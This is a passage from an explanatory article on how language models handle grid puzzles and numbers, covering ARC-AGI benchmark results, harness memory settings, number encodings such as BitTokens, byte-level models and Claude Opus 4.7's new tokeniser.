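Images made it slightly easier for models to find the rule but much harder to apply it. In one puzzle, GPT-4o concluded from the text that it should pick the most frequent number, but from the image it worked out the actual rule, which was to keep the large connected blocks of colour. Text separates vertically adjacent cells, which makes it harder to see which cells are connected but doesn't affect how often each number appears. However, when models had to produce an answer from an image, they confused cells with their neighbours.

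The benefit for finding rules was small, at 12 to 14 puzzles out of 400, and o4-mini's score from plain text varied by seven puzzles between two of the study's comparisons. But all three models gained, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The loss from applying rules to images was up to 82 puzzles, far too large to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models check their own answers. When o4-mini reviewed its answers as text for three rounds, its score rose from 42.25% to 43.25%. Reviewing them as images raised it to 44.75%, and using images to find the rules as well raised it to 46.75%. Both studies suggest giving a model text and images together, but the 2025 models did not come close to solving all the puzzles in either study.

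### A solver with no language

A system that processes the grid directly, rather than as text, should avoid the difficulties of text. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues built one that uses no language. It places each grid on a canvas of 64 by 64 squares, cuts the canvas into two-by-two patches, and predicts the colour of every cell in the answer. It has 18 million parameters and was trained only on ARC-style puzzles.

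For each new puzzle, the system trains again for about 70 seconds on the few solved examples. Hu and colleagues add to these examples by rotating and mirroring the grids and exchanging their colours. The system then predicts the answer from 510 shifted and resized versions of the test grid and submits the two most common predictions. ARC counts a puzzle as solved if either is correct.

Hu and colleagues' vision network solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Combining it with a second type of vision network raised this to 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. Among the language models they list for comparison, GPT-5 solved 44.0% and Grok 4 solved 66.7%.

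They also tested how much two-dimensional positions mattered. In a stripped-down version of the system, numbering positions by row and column instead of along a single line raised accuracy from 26.8% to 32.8%. In the finished system, going back to a single line lowered it only from 54.5% to 51.0%. The network, which had trained on grids, therefore lost some accuracy with flattened positions but still worked, although the two-by-two patches still provided information about which cells were close together.

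On ARC-AGI-2, the system solved 8.3% of the puzzles and the combined version solved 11.1%. The system received every grid in its original shape, so serialisation cannot explain these failures. A small network trained on little besides 400 kinds of puzzle may lack the knowledge for harder rules, but the low score is still evidence that reading the grid was not the only difficulty in ARC-AGI-2.

### Programs in place of grids

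According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, people without any training could solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. The best entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles and cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run, under rules that limited computing power.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because language models began to write programs instead of answer grids. In November 2025 the company Poetiq announced very high scores on ARC-AGI-1 with a system of this kind. According to The Decoder, the system ran the code a model had written, checked it and corrected the errors.

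Having the model write a program avoids several of the difficulties with text. The program refers to a cell by row and column, so the cell below (*r*, *c*) is always (*r* + 1, *c*), however wide the grid is. The computer fills in the answer, so the model doesn't have to write out up to 900 cells itself; o3 sometimes skipped a row when doing this in 2024. The program can also be tested on the puzzle's solved examples. Failure to turn each example input into exactly the right output shows that the model misread something or has the wrong rule, and it can try again.

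*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 competition entry in which several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, independently write and test programs. Another step inspects and revises their solutions. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, with only four graphics processors and no internet access.

The model still has to read the grids well enough to guess the rule, but the program does the exact work on individual cells. As with a calculator in arithmetic, the score measures the model and the program together. How much the programs contributed is unknown, because Frieder's entry also used extra training and many changes to how the model ran, and Frieder credits the combination rather than any one part.

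### Games scored by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. Each game has several levels, shown on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can move in four directions, click on a cell or use a few other controls, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

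The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical good human tester needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the level's score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels of which the model solves the first *k*, the score is

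*E* = min(1 + 2 + … + *k*, 1*S*₁ + 2*S*₂ + … + *nS*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

where unsolved levels have *S* = 0. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A model that solves the first three levels at human speed gets 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it gets 10%, even though it has solved the same levels. The bonus for beating the human on one level can make up for slowness on another, but can't raise the total above the weight of the levels solved.

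A model that scores 10% on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have solved more than a tenth of the levels. Reasoning does not lower the score under this formula, but every action a model wastes by walking into a wall it failed to notice does.

### One level, four descriptions

That makes reading the grid especially important. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that reading the grid, rather than planning, is the main obstacle in these games. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four forms. A typical person completes that level in about 10 actions.

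| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as 64 × 64 integers | 200 to 300, without solving the level |
| An image | 12 to 24 |
| An image and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

Under the scoring formula, 24 actions would earn about 17% for the level, 12 actions about 69%, and 6 the maximum of 115%. The difference between integer and image input is very large, but it comes from a single trial of one model on one level. Banwait acknowledges this, but also gives ranges where a single trial should give exact numbers. The experiment is good evidence that raw integers can make an easy level impossible for a strong model, but it does not show how often this happens.

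Banwait then compared ways of describing the games in words. An answer key, written beforehand, listed 28 points a good description should cover. A description that listed every cell and the connected blocks of colour covered 3. It was correct throughout, but it did not identify the object the player controls or the goal, and it classed a move counter as decoration. Adding a guess about what each object was for, and an easy way to test it, raised the score to 20. Adding relations that a program can calculate, such as which places the player can reach, raised it to 25. The best description was also shorter, at about 370 tokens against 3,500.

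These points measure how complete the descriptions were, not how well a model played with them. Part of the gain also came from doing some of the model's work for it, since the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game is supposed to find out what the objects are for. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to design the system, the guesses were far less reliable, with only 6 to 50% correct, while the calculated relations were always correct.

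The same problem affects another of Banwait's tests. On a harder level, Gemini failed when it had only screenshots, but solved the level in 6 actions when Banwait told it what each object did. Gemini could evidently plan, so it may have failed with screenshots because it could not work out the rules, rather than because it misread the images.

On all 25 public games, Banwait's full system, which runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 59.4% in a single pass without the written descriptions and 63.5% with them. The effect was much smaller than in the test on one level. The system acted by writing code in both runs, which may have made up for much of what the descriptions would have added.

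### What the model remembers between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI offered a different explanation for low scores. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it could finish commercial video games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has during a test.

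ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each full-size frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most 42 full-size frames from its history.

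OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarised old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The model received the frames as text in both cases, and OpenAI's tokeniser gave nearly every cell its own token. The score almost tripled even though the grids were tokenised and laid out in a line the same way. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created ARC, accepted the settings as fair because any OpenAI customer can use them and OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged that scores from different companies' settings are harder to compare.

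OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
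|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting in the table. More reasoning per action helped a great deal in the standard harness but made almost no difference when the reasoning was preserved. The extra effort on each move apparently made up for some of the reasoning that the standard harness did not keep.

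ARC Prize also reports that Astra kept track of the games by turning what it saw into logical rules and developing its own symbolic shorthand for the state of the game and its plans. In an invented example, a frame of 4,096 cells might become a line recording the player's position, that the key is missing, and that the door opens only with the key. Such a line suits a language model, as mathematical notation does, because later steps can refer to the door by name. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

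The memory and reading explanations therefore overlap, because better memory could raise scores partly by reducing how much a model has to read. A model that does not retain its conclusions has to interpret thousands of cells again before every move, and may misread them each time, whereas one that keeps a short symbolic account has to check the grid only for changes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the same model on the same games with text and with images, each with and without preserved reasoning. Neither Banwait nor OpenAI varied both the input format and whether reasoning was preserved.

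Two competition entries, Banwait's and Frieder's, offer a looser comparison. Both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics processor of the same type, with a nine-hour limit. Banwait's, which used elaborate descriptions, scored 16.53% on the hidden games. Frieder reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard for a system that tested ideas with a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The result fits the view that lasting notes matter more than a better picture of the grid. But Frieder also compressed the model and trained it further for one of the entries, so we cannot attribute the difference to the notes alone.

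### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system ran offline and earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (also reported in EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the larger prize for that benchmark remains unclaimed.

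The leading commercial models, which did not have to run within the competition's limits, scored as follows on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness also changes how far apart the models score. In the standard harness, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon is far behind both. When their reasoning is preserved, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score almost the same.

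Alexis Fox and co-authors took first place among the competition's papers with a memory system that keeps a complete record of the model's observations and actions and lets the model search it with code. The record does not have to fit into the model's input, and the model can retrieve an exact copy of an old frame when it needs one.

Small systems trained from scratch improved too. One with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, about three times the score of Hu and colleagues' combined system, which had 73 million. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good part of the difficulty lay in how such systems learn rather than in their size.

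These scores show that language models can solve abstract grid puzzles. In 2023, turning a puzzle on its side could be enough to make GPT-4 fail it, so it was reasonable to suspect that a model receiving a grid as a line of symbols could never handle it properly. By September 2026, a language model could learn an unfamiliar game on a grid of thousands of cells and usually finish its levels in fewer actions than a person.

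The narrower claim that results depend heavily on the software around the model has held up better. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry used programs to do the exact work on cells, and the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores required a harness that preserved reasoning. People who count those aids as part of the system will say that AI has solved these benchmarks. But in the standard harness, where the model has only its own notes, the best model still loses almost a fifth of the possible score.

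## 2023 to 2026: number embeddings, byte-level models and new tokenisers

Written reasoning, programs and better harnesses help the model cope with its input, but other researchers have changed the input itself. Some give each number a single token that carries its value, and others drop the fixed vocabulary and let the model group raw bytes. Commercial developers have been more cautious, although Anthropic replaced its tokeniser in April 2026.

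### Value as length

No vocabulary can hold a separate token for every number. xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses one token for all of them and stores the value in the length of its embedding. If **u** is the learned embedding of the number token, the number *x* enters the model as

*x* × **u**,

so the embedding of 20 is twice as long as the embedding of 10. To write a number, the model produces the number token, and a separate output layer reads the value from its internal state.

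This works only over a narrow range. A language model's layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, which would distort a value stored as length. According to Kreitner and colleagues, xVal therefore has to scale all its numbers to between −5 and 5. If the largest number is one million, 710 becomes 0.00355 and 711 becomes 0.003555. Large models often calculate in formats that keep only two or three significant digits, which makes these two values identical.

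### Numbers as points on circles

Fourier number embeddings, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name FoNE, also use one token per number but store the value as positions on a set of circles. Each circle contributes two entries to the embedding,

cos(2π*x*/*T*) and sin(2π*x*/*T*), for *T* = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on,

with further circles for the digits after the decimal point. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that ordinary models learn something similar for small numbers. Here the designers supply the circles in advance, and for numbers of any practical length.

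Addition is easy in this form, because the model can add the angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm. On the circle with *T* = 100, for example, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. The angles add up to 342 degrees, which represents 95. The model can treat each circle separately and never has to carry a 1. The size of the entries also stays the same for every number, so rescaling does no harm.

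Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues support this with a counting argument. Suppose the model can distinguish *P* positions on each circle, and there are *N* possible numbers. If it looks at only *s* circles to work out part of the product, it can tell apart at most *P*^*s* inputs, so in general it needs

*s* ≥ log *N* / log *P*.

With 10¹⁵ possible numbers and 1,000 positions per circle, computing each part of the answer requires at least five circles from each factor. Kreitner and colleagues conclude that a network has to convert the circles to digits, multiply the digits, handle the carries and convert the result back to circles.

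Their argument is too broad for whole numbers, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. It is stronger for the leading digits, which can depend on every digit of both factors.

They also tried putting the logarithm of each number on the circles. This turns multiplication into addition, since ln(*xy*) = ln *x* + ln *y*, but addition then no longer has a simple rule. They tried to build a model that could choose between the two forms and so have the advantages of both, but their attempts failed.

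### 710 in sixty-four bits

Kreitner and colleagues' own proposal, BitTokens, dates from October 2025. It uses the format in which most computers already store decimal numbers. The format has 64 binary digits, or bits: one for the sign *s*, 11 for the exponent *E*, and 52 for the digits themselves, called the significand. Together they stand for

*v* = (−1)^*s* × (1 + *b*₁/2 + *b*₂/4 + *b*₃/8 + …) × 2^(*E* − 1023).

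The number 710 is 1011000110 in binary, or 1.38671875 × 2⁹. Its encoding takes five steps.

1. The sign bit is 0, because the number is positive.
2. The exponent is 1023 + 9 = 1032, or 10000001000 in binary.
3. The significand is 011000110 followed by 43 zeros. The format leaves out the leading 1, since every ordinary number has one.
4. The software computes 1/710 and appends its 64 bits in the same way, which helps with division.
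5. Every 0 becomes −1 and every 1 stays 1. The software pads the list with zeros to the length of an embedding and adds it to the learned embedding of the number token.

In the invented BPE vocabulary for fifteen numbers, 710 was one token and 711 was two tokens. BitTokens represents each number as one token, and the first 64 entries of the two encodings differ only in the ninth bit of the significand, which is 0 for 710 and 1 for 711.

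To write a number, the model produces the number token, and an extra output layer gives a probability for each bit. Any probability above one half counts as a 1. Training scores each bit separately and gives all bits equal weight, so it doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is to the right one. If the correct answer is 7 (0111), an answer of 8 (1000) has all four bits wrong, while 3 (0011) has only one wrong. Kreitner and colleagues found that this was not a major problem in practice.

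Binary digits suit multiplication because each step is simple. The model adds the two exponents, compares the signs and multiplies the significands. Multiplying two bits gives 1 only if both are 1. All the bits are in one embedding, so a network can work on many of them at once.

Kreitner and colleagues trained six-layer models of 117 million parameters from scratch, on a budget of 10 billion tokens. The training data mixed ordinary web text with 30 million examples of each number task, and training on the hardest tasks started with easy examples. The numbers were positive and negative, with magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer after learning all its tasks together, and the average number of tokens in a multiplication problem and its answer.

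| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| Single-digit tokens | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| Fourier | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

BitTokens did best on all three, using about a sixth as many tokens as single digits. The advantage in addition is small. In multiplication, it shrinks when a model trains on that task alone, with single-digit tokens scoring 96.4% for correct leading digits and BitTokens 98.5%. In division, the gap remains large, at 77.3% for single-digit tokens and 99.5% for BitTokens.

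Changing one part of the method at a time shows which parts matter. Replacing bits with decimal digits cut the leading-digit score for multiplication from 99% to 53%, and removing the appended 1/*x* cut the division score from 99.5% to 35%. A good encoding is also not enough by itself for a model to learn a method for multiplying. Without training examples ordered from easy to hard, BitTokens scored only 38.5% on multiplication, below the 48.4% of single-digit tokens trained the same way.

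BitTokens also did worse than ordinary tokens at finding the mean of two to five numbers, scoring 53.4% compared with 97.6% for three-digit tokens and 96.5% for single-digit tokens. Kreitner and colleagues explain that a model writing several tokens can refine its answer one digit at a time, while a model writing one token has to finish the whole calculation in a single forward pass. Encoding a number as one token therefore avoids splitting it, but leaves the model less computation for producing it. None of the encodings did well on powers or standard deviations.

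Learning numbers this way did not make the models worse at text. When trained on a mix of text and arithmetic, the BitTokens model predicted text much better than the others. This is probably a side effect of the training procedure, which gave each model more examples of whatever it was doing badly at, so a model that learned arithmetic quickly got more text examples. Among models trained on text alone, the differences were small.

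Nobody knows yet how BitTokens would work in a large model. Kreitner and colleagues list several open questions, including whether a model would still memorise numerical facts well and how it would determine how many digits to write. Encoding a number as a value also discards how it was written. The values 4.10 and 4.1 are equal, but they are different versions of a program, and a telephone number that begins with a zero is not a quantity. A commercial model would need reliable rules for which strings of digits to convert, and Kreitner and colleagues so far still split even scientific notation, such as 9.6e42, into pieces.

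### A value in front of the digits

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (January 2026) avoids some of these problems by keeping the digits. It puts an extra token in front of each number, so "14 apples" becomes the extra token followed by "1", "4" and "apples". A small network computes the extra token's embedding from the number's value and from features such as how many digits it has. The model can then use both the number's size and its written form.

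This is difficult when the model writes a number, because the extra token comes before the digits, when the value is not yet known. The model therefore estimates the embedding from its internal state and then writes the digits. To make the estimate useful, training runs each example twice, once with the true value and once with the estimate, which doubles the compute needed for training.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, who proposed the method, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 21.9 million exercises covering whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, with up to seven digits. All the models used a separate token for each digit. The baseline got 68.7% of the test exactly right, and the better of two value-aware versions got 72.4%. Most of the gain came from a few operations. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.6% on division and from 24.5% to 36.7% on multiplication, but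 only from 66.0% to 68.2% on addition.

A rival method, NumeroLogic, scored much higher on multiplication (54.5%) but lower overall. It has the model write the number of digits in the answer before the answer itself. The digit count gives only the rough size of a number, and writing it adds tokens and therefore forward passes. The value-aware model also has one extra token per number, and the experiment did not test a version with an empty token in the same place, so some of that model's gain may come from the additional computation rather than the value.

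### A calculator between two layers

A more radical option is to do the arithmetic inside the model but outside its learned network. *IGC* adds a calculator module after one of Llama 3.1's first layers and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. When the user's question ends, a small trained network picks out the two numbers and the operation. Ordinary code computes the exact result, and a second trained network feeds it back into the positions where the model writes its answer. The model doesn't need to write out intermediate steps, and it can learn to ignore the module when a question involves no arithmetic.

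On simple problems with numbers of up to five digits, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the module got 99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications right, and 98% of divisions. A version with the same number of extra parameters but no calculator, trained on the same data, got 95% of additions and 22% of multiplications right. The module was trained on only 10,000 examples.

The calculator produced these scores, but it needs every digit exactly and Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes, so the module must have recovered the separate digits from the tokens almost without error. There are only 1,110 tokens of one to three digits, and a network can learn which digits each one contains. The Llama without a calculator lacked a way to multiply.

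The module handles numbers only up to a length fixed in advance, ten digits in this version, and makes only one calculation per question. Its training examples have to state which calculation to do. The tests used questions in easily recognised forms, such as "What is 892 - 8?", so they do not show how well the module would find the right calculation in a longer problem.

### Models that group their own bytes

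Number embeddings don't change how words are tokenised. A byte-level model drops the fixed vocabulary and reads raw bytes, so every English letter and digit is a separate input. This makes inputs much longer, and recent designs reduce the computation they require by having the model group bytes as it processes them.

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from December 2024, decides where to cut by how predictable the text is.

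1. A small language model, trained beforehand, reads the text and gives a probability *p* for each possible next byte.
2. From these the system calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the next byte is hard to guess.
3. Where the entropy exceeds a set threshold, a new group begins. After "strawb" the rest of the word is easy to guess, so "erry" would normally stay in the same group.
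4. A small network combines the bytes of each group into one embedding.
5. The main network, which holds most of the parameters, runs once per group.
6. Another small network turns the main network's output back into single bytes.

If *g* is the average number of bytes in a group, the cost per byte is roughly

cost of the main network / *g* + cost of the small networks.

Longer groups therefore reduce the computation the model needs, and the designers can lengthen them by raising the threshold, whereas lengthening BPE tokens requires a larger vocabulary. The method also uses more computation where the text is hard to predict, such as in the digits of an unfamiliar number, which would tend to fall into short groups.

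Meta trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters. With equal training compute, they performed about as well as models with the Llama 3 tokeniser. Using longer groups of bytes could cut the computation needed to run them by up to half, with a small loss of accuracy. On a test of spelling and letter manipulation, the byte model scored about twice as high as a Llama 3 model trained on the same data, and it could spell out words almost perfectly. But it was hardly better at inserting or deleting a letter, so editing a word evidently takes more than access to its letters.

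In the Byte Latent Transformer, the rule for cutting comes from a separate model and does not change when the main one trains. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu presented in 2025, learns where to cut together with everything else. Its first layers turn each byte into an internal state. For each pair of neighbouring bytes, H-Net then compares the two states and calculates the probability of a cut,

*p* = (1 − similarity) / 2,

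where similarity runs from −1 for opposite states to 1 for identical directions. It starts a new group when *p* is at least one half, in other words when a byte's state has little in common with the one before. The main network receives only the first state of each group, and later layers spread its output over all the bytes again.

A yes-or-no decision like this normally blocks training, because a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change the result. H-Net avoids this by blending each group's output with the previous one when *p* is uncertain, so a slightly better cut leads to a slightly better prediction. An extra training term keeps the average group near a chosen length, because otherwise the model could make every byte its own group.

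The same step can be repeated to make groups of groups. Given the same amount of computation, an H-Net with two such levels predicted text better than a model with BPE tokens, and performed about as well as a BPE model twice its size. It also handled misspelled input better. The gains were larger in Chinese, program code and DNA, where spaces give a tokeniser little or no help in finding sensible units.

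Both designs require training a new model from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) instead made Bolmo, released in December 2025, by converting its existing model Olmo 3. Ai2 replaced Olmo 3's tokeniser and embeddings with small networks that read and write bytes, trained only these networks at first, and then briefly trained the whole model. The conversion used less than 1% of the usual training data. Bolmo stayed close to Olmo 3 on most tests and was much better at questions about letters. Because the two models share most of their earlier training, comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of reading bytes than comparing unrelated models, although Bolmo's additional training may account for some of the gain.

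There is little evidence on how well byte-level models do mathematics. The main tests of H-Net and Meta's Byte Latent Transformer covered common sense and general knowledge, plus some programming for Meta's model, but not arithmetic. A byte model receives numbers as single digits, so it probably has the same strengths and weaknesses as a model with single-digit tokens. Arithmetic should be easier to learn from scratch than with three-digit groups, but the format would not reduce the number of steps in a long multiplication.

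The commercial models that outsiders have been able to examine still have fixed vocabularies, probably for practical reasons. Developers have built their training software, serving systems and even prices around tokens, and groups of bytes whose length depends on the text are awkward to process in large batches. The most visible benefit of dropping fixed vocabularies is better spelling, which matters to few paying customers, and a reasoning model can often spell correctly by writing the letters out. Fixed vocabularies can also accept any input, because they include single bytes for text they do not otherwise cover.

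### Number rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Buckley predicted that all future models would group digits from the right, and this led many people to believe that the practice has become standard. The table lists how some models from 2025 and 2026 split numbers.

| Model | How it cuts digits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-OSS | Up to three, from the left | Published tokeniser |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Up to three, from the left | Published tokeniser |
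| Kimi K2 | Up to three, from the left | Published tokeniser |
| Llama 4 | Up to three, from the left | Published tokeniser |
| Qwen3 | Single digits | Published tokeniser |
| Gemini 2.5 | Single digits | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Arcee Trinity Large | Up to three, from the right | Developer's report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed, probably up to three from the right | Outside tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 | Undisclosed, probably the same | Outside tests |

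Only Anthropic and Arcee seem to group digits from the right, while most of the others still group from the left. Habit may explain this, since the usual splitting rule takes up to three digits at a time and software reads text from the front. To group from the right, the rule also has to look ahead and cut only where the number of remaining digits is a multiple of three.

Buckley thought developers could make the change without retraining, by adding a tokeniser option that regroups numbers when the model is in use. When adding numbers of 18 to 20 digits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got every answer right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 35.3% right. But in 2025 GPT-5 added long numbers almost perfectly when it reasoned in writing, even though it grouped digits from the left, so OpenAI had less to gain from changing the rule.

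Sources disagree about how Qwen3 tokenises numbers. Kreitner and colleagues write that every model they tested except the two Gemini models used three-digit or BPE tokens for numbers, whereas *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* lists the Qwen models as using single digits. Qwen3's published tokeniser does use single digits. This gave Qwen3 no visible advantage over Kimi K2, which uses three-digit tokens. Qwen3 without written reasoning got 64.4% of additions and 18.2% of multiplications right, while Kimi K2 got 70.2% and 23.2%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

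OpenAI has changed its tokeniser's vocabulary more than its rule for splitting numbers. GPT-4's tokeniser has 100,277 entries, and the one for o1 and GPT-5 has 200,019, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. The extra entries mainly shorten the token sequences for text that the old tokeniser cut into many pieces. An English sentence about buying a train ticket to Tokyo takes 13 tokens with either tokeniser.

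### The tokeniser of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokeniser in April 2026. The company said the tokeniser "improves how the model processes text" but produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. The price per token stayed the same, so the same text could cost more.

Users soon measured the increase with Anthropic's token-counting service. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that Opus 4.7's system prompt took 7,335 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with Opus 4.6. That is 1.46 times as many, which is above the stated range. A 30-page PDF took only 1.08 times as many. A large screenshot took three times as many, but only because Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution. A small picture took almost the same number with both models.

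In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville), the model marketplace OpenRouter found that costs rose by 12 to 27% for customers who switched to Opus 4.7 from the earlier version, except on short prompts. The increase also reflects how much the new model writes, so it does not measure the effect of the tokeniser alone.

The most detailed comparison by type of text is stas-in-ops' *opus 4.7* (2026), which covers 53 languages and 12 kinds of data. English prose took 31% more tokens, program code 22% more, and names in code such as getUserByEmail 51% more. Token counts for Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and digits were unchanged.

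These results suggest that Anthropic removed many long English tokens from the vocabulary. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's token counts, supports this. Its list of known tokens has 48,813 entries for the older models and 15,283 for Opus 4.7. "Hello" in lower case is one token in the first list but needs two in the second, such as h|ello. The lists seem reliable for English and code, since *ctok* gave the exact token count for all 250 program documents held out for testing.

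The new Claude tokeniser splits some runs of a repeated letter into one token per letter. According to kb.iter.ca's *New Claude tokenizer notes* (2026), 80,000 x's in a row count as 80,011 tokens, whereas the old tokeniser grouped them in fours. The extra 11 match the fixed number of tokens that *ctok* adds for each message. The new tokeniser still groups a row of c's in pairs, so Anthropic has not adopted a general rule of one token per letter.

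Token counts cannot show whether Claude groups digits from the left or the right, because both give the same count for a number of any length. For example, 12345 takes two tokens whether it is split as 12|345 or 123|45. *ctok* prints 12|345, but its makers warn that it reproduces Anthropic's counts, not its exact splits. The best evidence for grouping from the right remains Buckley's copying test, which he ran on Claude 3. The token counts for digits did not change in Opus 4.7, so the grouping rule probably did not change either.

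According to *ctok*, the later Claude models Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 kept the new vocabulary but use six fixed tokens per message instead of 11. Opus 5 also stopped counting spaces at the end of a message. Neither change affects how the models process numbers or words.

Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at many tasks, particularly difficult programming, but it is unclear how much the new tokeniser contributed, because Anthropic changed several other things at once. The new model reasons for longer at high effort settings, processes images at more than three times the resolution, follows instructions more literally and makes better use of notes it has saved in files. The announcement gives no result for a model that differed only in its tokeniser, and does not specify which tasks the improved text processing should help.

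Improved tokens for Greek probably don't explain why Opus 4.7 succeeded at an Ancient Greek exercise that depends on accents. Kopel, a commenter on LessWrong, tested whether the new tokeniser handled accented letters more cleanly and found that the Greek words had essentially the same tokens as before. The only clear difference was that each blank to be filled in, written as three underscores, had become one token instead of two. The unchanged digit counts likewise suggest that the new tokeniser doesn't explain any gains in arithmetic.

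The number of tokens also does not predict how good a model will be. Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenisers on six measures, most of them forms of compression, and found that none predicted scores on English tests after accounting for model size. In multilingual tests, the measures did help predict how well models did in each language. Opus 4.7's longer encoding of English therefore does not indicate whether the model is better or worse.

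To find out what the new tokeniser contributed, Anthropic would have to run the experiment Singh and Strouse described for number tokens, using its old and new vocabularies. Even then, the model with the new tokens would use about 31% more forward passes to write the same English prose. Training a second pair of models with equal computation instead of equal text would help separate the benefit of shorter tokens from the benefit of using more of them.
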